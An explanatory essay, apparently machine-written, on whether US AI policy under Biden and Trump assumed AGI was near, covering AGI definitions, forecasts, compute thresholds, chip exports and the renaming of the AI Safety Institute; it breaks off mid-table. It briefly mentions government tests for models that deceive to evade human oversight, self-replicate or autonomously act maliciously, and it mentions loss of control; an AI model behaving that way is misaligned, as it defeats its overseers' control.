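# From AI safety to AI dominance in US policy since 2025, and what became of the assumption that AGI is near

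## What would it mean for a government to plan on AGI arriving soon?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is hypothetical AI that would match or exceed capable humans across most cognitive work. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek among the firms that have said they aim to build it. In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that treated advanced AI largely as a source of risks for government to measure and reduce. President Donald Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and his officials have since described AI mostly as a contest with China that the United States must win.

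The older framing emphasizes safety and the newer one dominance, but neither specifies when AGI will arrive. A government could fear AGI and expect it in 2060, or want to win the race to AGI and expect it to be built before the next election. Making the near-term-AGI assumption means planning as though AGI could arrive within about one presidential term, and choosing the policies that make most sense if it does. It is hard to tell from speeches whether Washington ever held that assumption, and whether it still did at the end of 2026, partly because people often mean different things by AGI.

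### The vocabulary

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time, so the models that qualify change every few months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes frontier AI as particularly capable general-purpose AI, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) deliberately sets no threshold of size or computing power.

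Legislators usually want a limit they can enforce, so they base it on compute, which is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. According to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced companion bills that would pause work on systems trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A threshold like this is easy to check but goes out of date, because a better training method can produce the same capability with fewer operations.

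Superintelligence, in its technical sense, is AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every field. One route to it is for AI systems to do the work of improving their successors. Capability might then rise very fast, which is called a take-off. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act to require disclosure and audits of "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Take-off matters to strategists because a one-year lead could be decisive if take-off is fast, whereas without a fast take-off the country in second place catches up a year later.

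"Super Intelligence", written as two capitalised words, means something different. Since September 2026 it has been the US executive branch's official replacement for the term "artificial intelligence". Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, pointed out that Trump had taken over an existing term of art. But the order that made the name official, reprinted in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives it the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" already had in federal statute, which presumably covers even fairly simple software.

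### How "AGI by 2028" can be true and false at once

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at most economically valuable work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. The same system could count as AGI under one definition but not the other.

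Hendrycks and colleagues base their measure of AGI on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, psychologists' classification of human mental abilities, which draws on about a century of test results. They take ten broad abilities from it, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and weight each at 10%. They test AI systems on tasks adapted from human psychological tests, and a score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and remember them.

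A system in 2028 might do most paid work better than the people who currently do it, without supervision, but still be unable to store new memories and rely on notes it writes to itself. It would meet OpenAI's definition of AGI. On the test that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, it could score at most 90%, which is too low to count as AGI. They say they are defining human-level AI, not "economy-level AI", and they don't offer the score as a predictor of automation. Two witnesses before a Senate committee could therefore agree on every fact about the system and still honestly disagree about whether AGI had arrived.

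Other definitions widen the range. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S. China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of that advisory body's annual report to Congress, describes AGI as systems that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". Most researchers would call that superintelligence. A machine could score 100% against the well-educated adult and still fall well short of the Commission's definition. METR uses a definition that requires AI to do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert would, including complicated projects that take months. It also lists a financial definition ($100 billion in profits) and a five-level scale that Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2023. That scale already classed ChatGPT as "Emerging AGI", so by its terms a form of AGI existed before Trump took office.

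In February 2025, a few weeks into Trump's term, forecasts on the public site Metaculus made AGI before the term ends in January 2029 more likely than not under one definition and less likely than not under another. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* had a median answer of 21 October 2027 from 1,523 forecasters. The companion question about the first "general" AI system had a median of 31 July 2032. Much the same people were answering with much the same evidence, but the second question is stricter. By the criteria that Longterm Wiki reproduces, the system must have general robotic abilities and survive a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it as a computer.

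Metaculus forecasters also expected about 42 months to pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. Adding that to their median date for weak AGI gives a rough estimate of spring 2031 for superintelligence, oddly more than a year before their date for "general" AI. This is probably because the stricter question about general AI also requires robotic abilities. Metaculus will accept a "confident credible statement by its developers" as settling the weaker question, so a company could in principle settle it with a convincing announcement.

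Some researchers think the problem is the concept of AGI itself, not just loose wording. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition isn't general in any meaningful way, so it is a poor standard for generality, and that no system with finite resources could perform well at everything. If that is right, a date for AGI may not mean much, but a government could still plan sensibly for machines that do most desk work without deciding whether to call them general. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) offers a more practical lesson by checking what each family of definitions leaves unstated. For instance, the well-educated-adult definition doesn't specify whether a system counts if it performs only when somebody prompts it, which would matter a good deal to an employer or a labour ministry.

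### Framing and forecast

People can change how they frame AI, meaning what they say it is for or what it threatens, without changing their forecasts of how soon it will have particular capabilities. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) studied 14 texts that influential AI executives published between 2017 and 2025, coding each sentence for how far it expressed faith in technology as the answer to social problems. After the launch of ChatGPT, the texts grew more polarised and, on the whole, more enthusiastic. This is evidence of a change in framing among business leaders, but the study doesn't cover officials or show whether any of the executives had come to expect AGI sooner.

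Crossing the two framings with a near and a distant forecast gives four positions. Each has a policy that suits it.

| | Near forecast | Distant forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framing | Pause training of the largest models until a federal review process exists | Test the AI systems already in use, on an ordinary timetable |
| Dominance framing | Fund a crash programme to build AGI before China does | Sell American chips and models worldwide to win the market |

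The Sanders and Casar bills belong at the top left. Landes reports penalties of up to 20 years in prison for breaking the pause, and a country would be unlikely to impose such penalties to prevent something it expected in 2060. A possible example for the top right comes from the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, the annual defence policy law. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, a Pentagon team has until 2028 to assess the department's major AI systems and disbands by 2030. That pace seems sensible only if the systems of 2028 will resemble today's.

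The advisory commission's main AI proposal of November 2024 is at the bottom left. It called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, with the aim of "racing to and acquiring" AGI. A crash programme makes sense if AGI can be built soon and being first matters a great deal. Selling chips and models abroad fits the opposite expectation, that AI will spread over decades, as aircraft and telephone networks did, and that the country with the most customers will set the standards.

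The positions overlap more than they appear to in a table. Someone can want the United States to reach AGI first because they think AGI is dangerous and a rival might be careless with it, which is a safety argument for a dominance policy. People can also back a policy without believing the forecast that goes with it. Some people support crash programmes because they want more spending on science, or export drives because they want more exports.

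### Four signs of the assumption

Four things would suggest that a government is planning on AGI arriving soon: officials give a date or a probability for it, adopt a policy that makes sense only if it is near, give up money or advantage because they expect it soon, or prepare for consequences such as loss of control, theft of models and mass job loss. All four signs can mislead, but they are needed because framing won't settle the matter.

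A stated date for AGI is the plainest evidence that a government expects it soon, but also the easiest to produce. A company that needs investors has a reason to say "soon", as does an agency that wants a budget. Silence is no more reliable, because an official who privately expected machines to take over most desk work by 2028 would have good electoral reasons not to say so. Hindustan Times cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails on AI and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community. Grand terms can also mislead, because an agency that writes "Super Intelligence" on its website is following an instruction about terminology.

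Few policies make sense only if AGI is near. Data centres, power stations and chip factories are useful for the AI that already exists, so building them is compatible with almost any forecast. The crash programme comes closer to a real test, but the commission can only advise Congress, so its proposal is evidence about the commission and not about the government unless somebody funds it. Martina and Tong (2024), in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*, noted that the commission offered no specific investment strategies. When Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners the following February, they still wanted lawmakers to take up the idea.

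The strongest evidence that a government is planning on AGI arriving soon is probably its willingness to give up something it values. Leaders who believed that the next three years of compute would decide the century should be very reluctant to sell advanced chips to their main rival, whatever the revenue. Still, the Trump administration's December 2025 decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers is shaky evidence of disbelief in near-term AGI. Lau and colleagues describe months of lobbying beforehand by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had cultivated a close relationship with Trump, and a president can believe in near-term AGI and still give way to a friend. Also, although the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, none had shipped. A ban on chip sales would be equally shaky evidence of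 belief in near-term AGI, since a government might impose one purely because of what a rival's army could do with today's AI.

Preparing for the consequences of AGI covers three worries, which are loss of control, theft and mass job loss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Theft matters because a rival who copies a finished model avoids the cost of developing it. Lawfare describes a provision in the same defence law that directs the National Security Agency to write guidance against such theft. Mass job loss is the most contested of the three. METR says that AGI may or may not depress wages or cause mass unemployment, depending on how fast firms adopt it and what regulators allow.

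Congress has also ordered a committee of senior Pentagon officials to plan for systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence" (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, 2025). This is weak evidence that Congress expects AGI soon, because even a 5% chance of AGI by 2030 would justify a committee that meets four times a year. The section tells members to look "across multiple time horizons" without committing to a date, and it defines other terms, such as "innovation ecosystem", but not AGI. It is also better evidence of Congress's views than of those of the administration, which has to carry it out. A lack of visible preparation is weak evidence too, because governments often classify plans for responding to a loss of control over an AI system or for stopping a foreign service from stealing one.

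### Timeline

- 30 October 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
- 19 November 2024: The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommends a crash programme to reach AGI.
- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes Biden's order.
- 11 February 2025: Vice President JD Vance tells a summit in Paris that he has come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.
- June 2025: The Commerce Department renames the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
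- 23 July 2025: The White House publishes its AI Action Plan.
- December 2025: The administration agrees to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.
- 18 December 2025: The defence law for 2026, with its committee on AGI, takes effect.
- 29 September 2026: Trump orders agencies to say "Super Intelligence" and signs a voluntary accord with six technology companies, both of which Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) covers.
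- 4 October 2026: Trump announces a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as reported by Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.
- 3 November 2026: Democrats win majorities in the House and the Senate.

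## What did the Biden administration assume about AGI by January 2025?

In his two main AI policy documents, a 2023 executive order and a 2024 national security memorandum, Biden assumed that AI would keep improving quickly but didn't forecast AGI. At least one of his White House advisers on AI, Ben Buchanan, was much more definite. Within weeks of leaving office, he was telling journalists that AI capable of transforming society would probably arrive before the end of the decade. Trump could only have inherited the assumption that AGI was near if Biden's administration had made it, so it matters how many officials agreed with Buchanan.

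### The 2023 executive order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, eleven months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The Federal Register text, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), covers much besides safety, including visas for AI researchers, discrimination, privacy and the government's own use of AI. The strictest duties, in section 4, fall on companies building "dual-use foundation models", which the order defines by both their size and what they can do.

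To count, a model must have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers it adjusts as it learns) and be useful in a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. The definition gives three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automating powerful cyberattacks; and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception. A model with built-in safeguards still counts, presumably because users might get around them.

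Biden made these companies report to the government under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents power over private industry for national defence. The Commerce Department had 90 days to start collecting the reports. Companies had to describe any training under way or planned, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They also had to state who held each model's weights (another name for its parameters), since anyone with a copy can run the model. Finally, they had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for a model's flaws by attacking it or trying to make it misbehave.

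The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, had 270 days to write guidelines for those tests. Until it did, companies had to share the results of any tests they had already run on their models that covered biological weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, or using software to influence real or virtual events. They also had to share results on "the possibility for self-replication or propagation", which would include a model copying itself onto other computers. This part of the order did not let officials block the release of a model that did badly on the tests.

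The reporting duty applied at first to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the limit that Sanders and Casar later proposed for their pause. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks how developers train models, has estimated that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4, the leading model at the time. OpenAI has never published the figure, but if Epoch is about right, the threshold was five times what GPT-4 used, and probably no model on the market in October 2023 crossed it. Developers were increasing their training compute four- or fivefold each year, so Biden was in effect writing rules for models that were a year or so away. He set a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. These models are usually much smaller, but one might still help somebody design a pathogen.

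Owners of large computing clusters also had to report them, including their location and computing power. The cutoff was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take about 11.6 days to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs fall well short of the maximum, and at 40% of it training would take about a month. The government would therefore have known about any single American site that could train a reportable model in a month, even if the developer didn't report the model.

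The order defines 33 terms, including "crime forecasting" and "watermarking", but it doesn't define AGI, and section 4 doesn't mention AGI at all. The closest thing to a forecast in that section is an instruction to the Energy Department to build tests "capable of assessing near-term extrapolations of AI systems' capabilities", meaning tests that would work on models somewhat better than the current ones.

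Biden also gave federal agencies a long list of tasks. Those that bear most directly on dangerous capabilities were these.

| Who | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | Commission a National Academies study of how AI could increase biological risks | 120 days |
| Homeland Security | Evaluate how people might misuse AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 180 days |
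| White House science office | Write a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA | 180 days |
| Energy Department | Plan tools that test whether models produce nuclear, biological, chemical or infrastructure threats | 270 days |
| Commerce Department | Report on the risks and benefits of models whose weights anyone can download | 270 days |
| National security adviser and a deputy chief of staff | Propose a national security memorandum on AI | 270 days |

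The order covers self-replication and the protection of model weights, and one of its eight guiding principles includes a promise to adapt job training as AI changes work. Preparation for AGI would also address loss of control, theft of models and job loss, but these measures would make sense even to someone who thought AGI was 40 years off. A model far short of AGI could help an amateur make a weapon, and a foreign government would want to steal such a model. Employers can cause most of the workplace harms that Biden listed, such as undue surveillance and worse job quality, with ordinary software.

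### The October 2024 memorandum

On 24 October 2024, twelve days before the presidential election, Biden signed the memorandum that his order had called for. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets three objectives for the United States: to lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI, to use powerful AI for national security with appropriate safeguards, and to help build international rules for the technology.

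In one short paragraph on future progress, Biden wrote that nobody can predict technological change with certainty, but that the forces behind recent progress "show little sign of abating". He listed better algorithms, more efficient hardware, companies' growing willingness to invest, and larger sets of training data. He concluded that AI "may continue to become more powerful and general-purpose". This extrapolates from recent progress but gives no rate or end point, so it is compatible with either expecting AGI in 2027 or expecting the trend to fade in 2030.

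His conclusion from the growing generality of AI was also fairly modest. Agencies that used many separate, single-purpose tools might come to rely on a few shared systems. *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, puts the memorandum's length at nearly 40 pages. The memorandum does not mention AGI. A classified annex, which covers how to counter adversaries' use of AI among other sensitive matters, could contain a bolder forecast.

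The memorandum's testing duties are more suggestive of what officials expected from AI. Biden made the AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, the main point of contact for companies that wanted the government to test their models. The institute had 180 days to seek tests of at least two frontier models before their release. Testers would check whether each model could help with cyberattacks, speed up work on biological and chemical weapons, "autonomously carry out malicious behavior", or automate the development of other models with the same dangerous abilities. The test for automated development is the closest the memorandum comes to the idea of a take-off, though it covers only models that build other dangerous models and doesn't mention progress speeding up. Its inclusion still suggests that officials thought AI could become more than a tool for routine tasks such as writing emails.

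Other agencies had to test for threats that the institute couldn't examine in the open, and their deadlines were short for a bureaucracy. The National Security Agency had 120 days to develop rapid classified tests of whether models could assist cyberattacks. The Energy Department had the same time to try to develop a similar capacity for nuclear and radiological risks, and then had to finish its first evaluations of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it.

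However, companies could refuse the tests. The instruction to test two models was "subject to private sector cooperation", and the classified tests were also voluntary. The schedule left most of the work to whoever won the election, since even the 120-day deadlines fell in late February 2025. Several departments also had to send the president annual progress reports for at least five years, until 2029 or later. Agencies write annual reports whatever they expect, so this requirement is not evidence that nobody expected AGI before then.

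### The last two measures

In his final week in office, Biden took two further steps on AI. The larger was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion rule, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published on 13 January 2025. Earlier controls on advanced chips had concentrated on China, but the new rule required a licence to export them anywhere in the world, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. It also put new controls on the unpublished weights of the most advanced models. To soften the effect, the bureau added exceptions to the licence requirement and revised a scheme for pre-approving trusted data centres.

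The official reasons for the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, don't depend on AGI. In its summary, officials call the controls necessary to protect national security and foreign policy interests. *Advanced Compute Resources*, the bureau's guidance page for exporters, adds that the changes would "cultivate secure ecosystems for the responsible diffusion and use" of AI and advanced chips. The word "diffusion" suggests that officials expected American AI to spread around the world, and they wanted to decide where it went and on what security terms. That aim would be reasonable whether AGI was near or decades away.

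Still, the rule comes closer than anything else Biden did on AI to giving up something valuable to control compute. Nvidia and other American firms stood to lose sales, or at least have them delayed, in friendly countries as well as hostile ones. Someone who expected AGI soon would readily accept those losses or delays, but so would someone who only wanted to stop Chinese companies from buying chips through third countries or renting them there.

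The timing also weakens the rule as evidence, because Biden's officials wouldn't have to deal with the lost sales. Exporters had 120 days, until the middle of May, to comply with most of it. By then Trump's officials were in office, and that month they announced that they wouldn't enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

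The other measure was Executive Order 14141, on AI infrastructure, which Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, an online copy of federal law, dates to 14 January. In it, Biden offered federal land for large AI data centres. He argued that building them in the United States would help keep powerful future systems away from adversaries and would avoid dependence on other countries' facilities. He had made much the same case in the October memorandum, writing that the country had to keep building the most advanced computing infrastructure "to retain its lead in AI". Like most building programmes, the order is consistent with almost any forecast of AGI.

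### What Buchanan and Sullivan expected

On 4 March 2025, six weeks after Biden left office, the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein released a podcast interview titled "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming", in which Buchanan said that AGI was likely within Trump's term. Lee (2025), in *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, describes Buchanan's view slightly differently, as a belief that "transformative AI" would probably arrive before the end of the decade. Lee adds that Buchanan had been trying to convince journalists and policymakers to take the possibility more seriously.

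Transformative AI is usually defined by its effects, as AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. AGI is defined by its abilities, so either could arrive without the other. The end of the decade is also a year or two later than the end of Trump's term. Still, either version of Buchanan's forecast is roughly what the assumption that AGI is near requires, and he had held a senior post on AI policy until January.

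Buchanan's forecast was close to public ones. The end of the decade falls between the dates that Metaculus forecasters were then giving for weak AGI and for the stricter kind. "Knows" is a strong word because it suggests that the government had private evidence, perhaps from the AI companies or from intelligence, that AGI was on its way. Buchanan may well have seen secret evidence, but he wouldn't have needed any to reach his view.

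Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long doubted that current methods will lead to AGI soon, complained in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI* that Klein had declared AGI imminent "with too much certainty". He agreed with Klein that AGI will matter a great deal when it comes. His complaint applies better to Klein and the interview's title than to Buchanan, who said only that AGI was likely.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, who had overseen the drafting of the October memorandum, gave a similar warning. In his last days in office, he told Axios that the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe and whether America or China came out ahead. But his claim was about how much was at stake in those years, and it could be true without AGI if ordinary progress gave terrorists better biological weapons or one country's hackers a lasting advantage.

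### Did the expectation become policy?

The documents mostly support the view that Buchanan's and Sullivan's expectations were not government policy. In two long texts about advanced AI, the White House neither defined AGI nor set a deadline for it. It didn't propose a crash programme either. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended one in November 2024, a month after Biden had issued a memorandum that didn't include one. In it, he directed agencies to attract skilled immigrants, speed up building permits, protect companies' secrets and test their models, and he left the building of frontier models to private firms.

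On the other hand, advisers like Buchanan help to decide what goes into such documents, and the texts contain several things that fit his forecast, including the tests for self-replication, the concern about models that build other models, and the reporting threshold set above any model then on sale. He could hardly have put a date for AGI in a memorandum to a dozen or more departments and agencies, since many of their officials would have disagreed with it. It was much easier to ask for tests that would show whether AGI was getting close, because people could agree on the tests without agreeing on the forecast.

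Most likely, some senior people in Biden's White House expected AGI within a few years, while the government's policy was to watch for it rather than to plan as though it would arrive by 2028. A government planning for that date would probably have wanted the power to halt a dangerous release, and some plan for wages and employment if machines took over most desk work. Biden may have judged that he couldn't get either through Congress. But he had 15 months between the order and the end of his term, and the memorandum he issued near the end of that period still relied on companies to volunteer for tests.

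### Was the race already under way?

Biden's officials also talked about competition well before 2025, which makes the change under Trump look smaller. In the memorandum, which has "Leadership" in its title, the White House warned that the government "risks losing ground to strategic competitors" unless it put AI to use with responsible speed. It added that rivals were working hard to catch up and might soon spend more on research than American developers could match without government help. For the same reason, it made bringing in skilled foreign workers a national security priority. The memorandum never names China, but most readers would have understood that China was the main competitor.

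Outside readers took the document to be about a race. Castro (2024), writing approvingly for a technology think tank in *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States*, said the administration "takes the threat of the United States losing the global AI race seriously". In *The AGI Mythology*, the AI Now Institute, which criticises the industry, gives a similar account but disapproves. It argues that under both Biden and Trump the government acted as "chief enabler" of American firms in a race to AGI, using investment, executive power and a refusal to regulate.

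The institute's claim goes further than Castro's because it treats AGI as the goal. As evidence, it cites the Klein interview and a Trump order from January 2025. The interview shows what Buchanan believed, but not that Biden's subsidies and export rules were aimed at AGI, and the memorandum that set out Biden's aims doesn't mention AGI. "Regulatory inaction" is also an odd description of Biden's record. He used a wartime production law to make companies report on models they hadn't built yet, though he kept the safety tests voluntary, which fits the description better.

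Chip controls show the race most clearly. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim et al., 2025) reports that controls on semiconductor exports began under Trump in 2020 and that Biden's Commerce Department expanded them four times. *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (the law firm Mayer Brown, 2025) describes the AI Diffusion rule as the latest in a long series of such controls. If dominance means denying China the hardware it needs, Biden pursued it at least as hard as Trump had in his first term.

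However, Biden counted safety as part of leading. In the 2023 order he wrote that leadership "is not measured solely by the technological advancements our country makes", and that it also meant developing safeguards and promoting them abroad. He wanted the government to promote safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors". A year later the memorandum again counted American leadership on global norms as a measure of success, alongside better technology. It also required the State Department to write a strategy for international AI rules, with guidance on engaging with competitors. Someone who sees AI purely as a race has little reason to help a rival make its models safer, unless they also fear that the rival's unsafe models could harm everyone.

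Siddiqui and colleagues compared US and Chinese documents on AI and briefly discussed the change of president as background. They found considerable continuity across Trump's first term, Biden's term and the start of Trump's second in chip controls, efforts to shape global technical standards and a limited willingness to talk to Beijing. They wrote that the "most notable shift" so far was in framing, because Trump's officials avoided the word "safety". They were writing only a few months into his second term, and some of the continuity did not last. For example, they noted that Trump had kept the US AI Safety Institute, but the Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025, removing "safety" from its name.

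## What did revoking the 2023 executive order remove, and what survived?

When Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, he ended the requirement that AI companies report on their largest models. Few models were large enough to be covered by then. The rest of Biden's AI policy changed more slowly. Officials revised the guidance for federal agencies, renamed the AI Safety Institute but had it continue testing models, and left the 2024 national security memorandum in force until June 2026. These choices are some evidence of whether officials objected to regulation, to Biden's social aims or to the idea that AGI was close.

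### Two orders in four days

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. Trump gave that count in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, which he signed that March. The AI order is 59th in the list printed in the Federal Register (2025), between an order on Covid-19 vaccination and one on sanctions over the West Bank. In the opening section, Trump justifies all the revocations together by complaining about diversity programmes, open borders and climate policy, but he doesn't mention AI.

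Trump was also keeping a campaign promise. According to *On day one, Trump rescinds Biden executive order on AI*, which quotes Reuters, the 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order on the grounds that it hindered innovation. Republicans had therefore decided to revoke it before Trump's new officials could form a government view of AGI.

An executive order is mainly an instruction from the president to the executive branch, and revoking it doesn't automatically cancel what agencies have already done under it. Trump therefore told the heads of his domestic and economic policy councils to review actions taken under the revoked orders, and to rescind, replace or amend them where appropriate. He also gave his national security adviser 45 days, until 6 March, to recommend which of Biden's national security memoranda to rescind.

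Three days later, Trump signed an order specifically about AI, Executive Order 14179, published as the Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its one-sentence policy section makes it American policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump added that AI systems must be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He didn't mention AGI, and he took his definition of AI from existing federal law. "Dominance" could mean selling the most AI or being the first to build AGI, and the two-page order doesn't specify which.

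The rest of the order sets out procedure. Trump's science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify anything that might hinder the new policy. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so, as far as the law allowed. Until that was done, they had to offer every available exemption. The same three advisers had 180 days, until 22 July 2025, to write an action plan, which the White House published a day late. The White House budget office had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI.

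The White House's fact sheet for the second order, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), accused Biden of "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI". It presented the new policy as a continuation of Trump's first term, citing his 2019 order on AI and his 2020 guidance for agencies, both from before ChatGPT.

The fact sheet also credits the second order with revoking Biden's, although the second order describes Biden's as already revoked. Trump made the same claim in December 2025, writing in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that he had used the second order to revoke his "predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry". He had given the correct account in a March 2025 letter to the Speaker of the House, printed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions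 of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). He wrote the letter because Biden's order had amended a 2015 order that declared a national emergency over malicious cyber activity, and he confirmed that the emergency was still in effect.

### What ended and what continued

| Part of Biden's policy | Position on 20 January 2025 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on large models and computing clusters | One survey issued, quarterly reports only proposed | The duty lapsed before quarterly reports began |
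| Studies and evaluations due within 270 days | Last deadline six months past | Finished work stood, but officials reviewed actions based on it |
| Guidance on how agencies use and buy AI | In force | Trump ordered a revision within 60 days |
| Visa policies for skilled workers | In force | Under review, with no clear outcome at first |
| National security memorandum | In force for three months | Trump replaced it in June 2026 |
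| Voluntary testing of frontier models | Agreements signed with OpenAI, Anthropic and others | Testing continued under CAISI |
| Separate order on AI data centres | Six days old | Trump revoked it on 23 July 2025 |

The reporting duty is the clearest loss. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent AI developers a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's deadline. That September it proposed a permanent system (Federal Register, 2024). Companies would have reported quarterly on any training run or computing cluster above Biden's thresholds, including those planned for the next six months. They would then have had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions about the details his order required. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm that for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

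The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies crossed the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies", and wrote that the threshold for models was higher than "all or virtually all models in use". It expected the survey to take new respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year, roughly the work of two and a half full-time employees. A requirement this limited seems unlikely to have paralysed the industry. Companies may have worried more about what would follow, since the bureau expected the number of firms covered to grow, and a government that collects safety tests might later want to act on them.

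The system was still a proposal when Biden left office. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025), an article about the bureau's plans, included the proposed rule's title, but by then Trump had withdrawn the instruction that the rule was meant to carry out. The underlying power survived. The bureau relied on the Defense Production Act, and an older order that Trump did not revoke had delegated the president's authority under that law to the Commerce Department. In principle, his officials could have surveyed AI companies again immediately after the revocation.

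They might even have wanted to, because the bureau's first argument for reporting was about competition. It said American defence companies would need the most capable models to stay internationally competitive, so officials had to know who was building them to decide whether to "stimulate development". The bureau discussed unreliable models, cyberattacks on them and their use by terrorists or hostile states only after that. A government trying to win an AI race could have used most of the information in these reports.

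The two budget office memoranda dealt with the government's own software. Fortune (2025) described Biden's policy as requiring agencies to show that their AI tools weren't harming the public or stop using them. Trump ordered the memoranda revised rather than repealed, and in June 2026 the White House was still citing a newer budget office memorandum, M-25-21, for its AI "governance requirements". A guest on Just Security's podcast read the new memoranda as "a continued spur" to agencies to find ways AI could make them more efficient. An agency that uses an algorithm to decide who receives benefits needs some rules for it, regardless of how near AGI is.

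Some other effects were slow to emerge. Biden had wanted to attract AI researchers from abroad. The American Immigration Lawyers Association could not tell from Trump's second order whether officials would undo several policies on visas for people with exceptional skills and on admitting entrepreneurs.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that for far too long "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national ...". He added, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards."

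Lutnick's complaint doesn't fit the institute very well, because companies had chosen to work with it. According to *US removes ‘safety’ from AI Safety Institute*, the institute had signed memorandums of understanding with major American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Lutnick may have feared that voluntary standards would become compulsory in practice if customers or courts came to expect companies to follow them, but he kept the voluntary approach and told CAISI to make more such agreements.

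| | AI Safety Institute | CAISI, as Lutnick described it |
|---|---|---|
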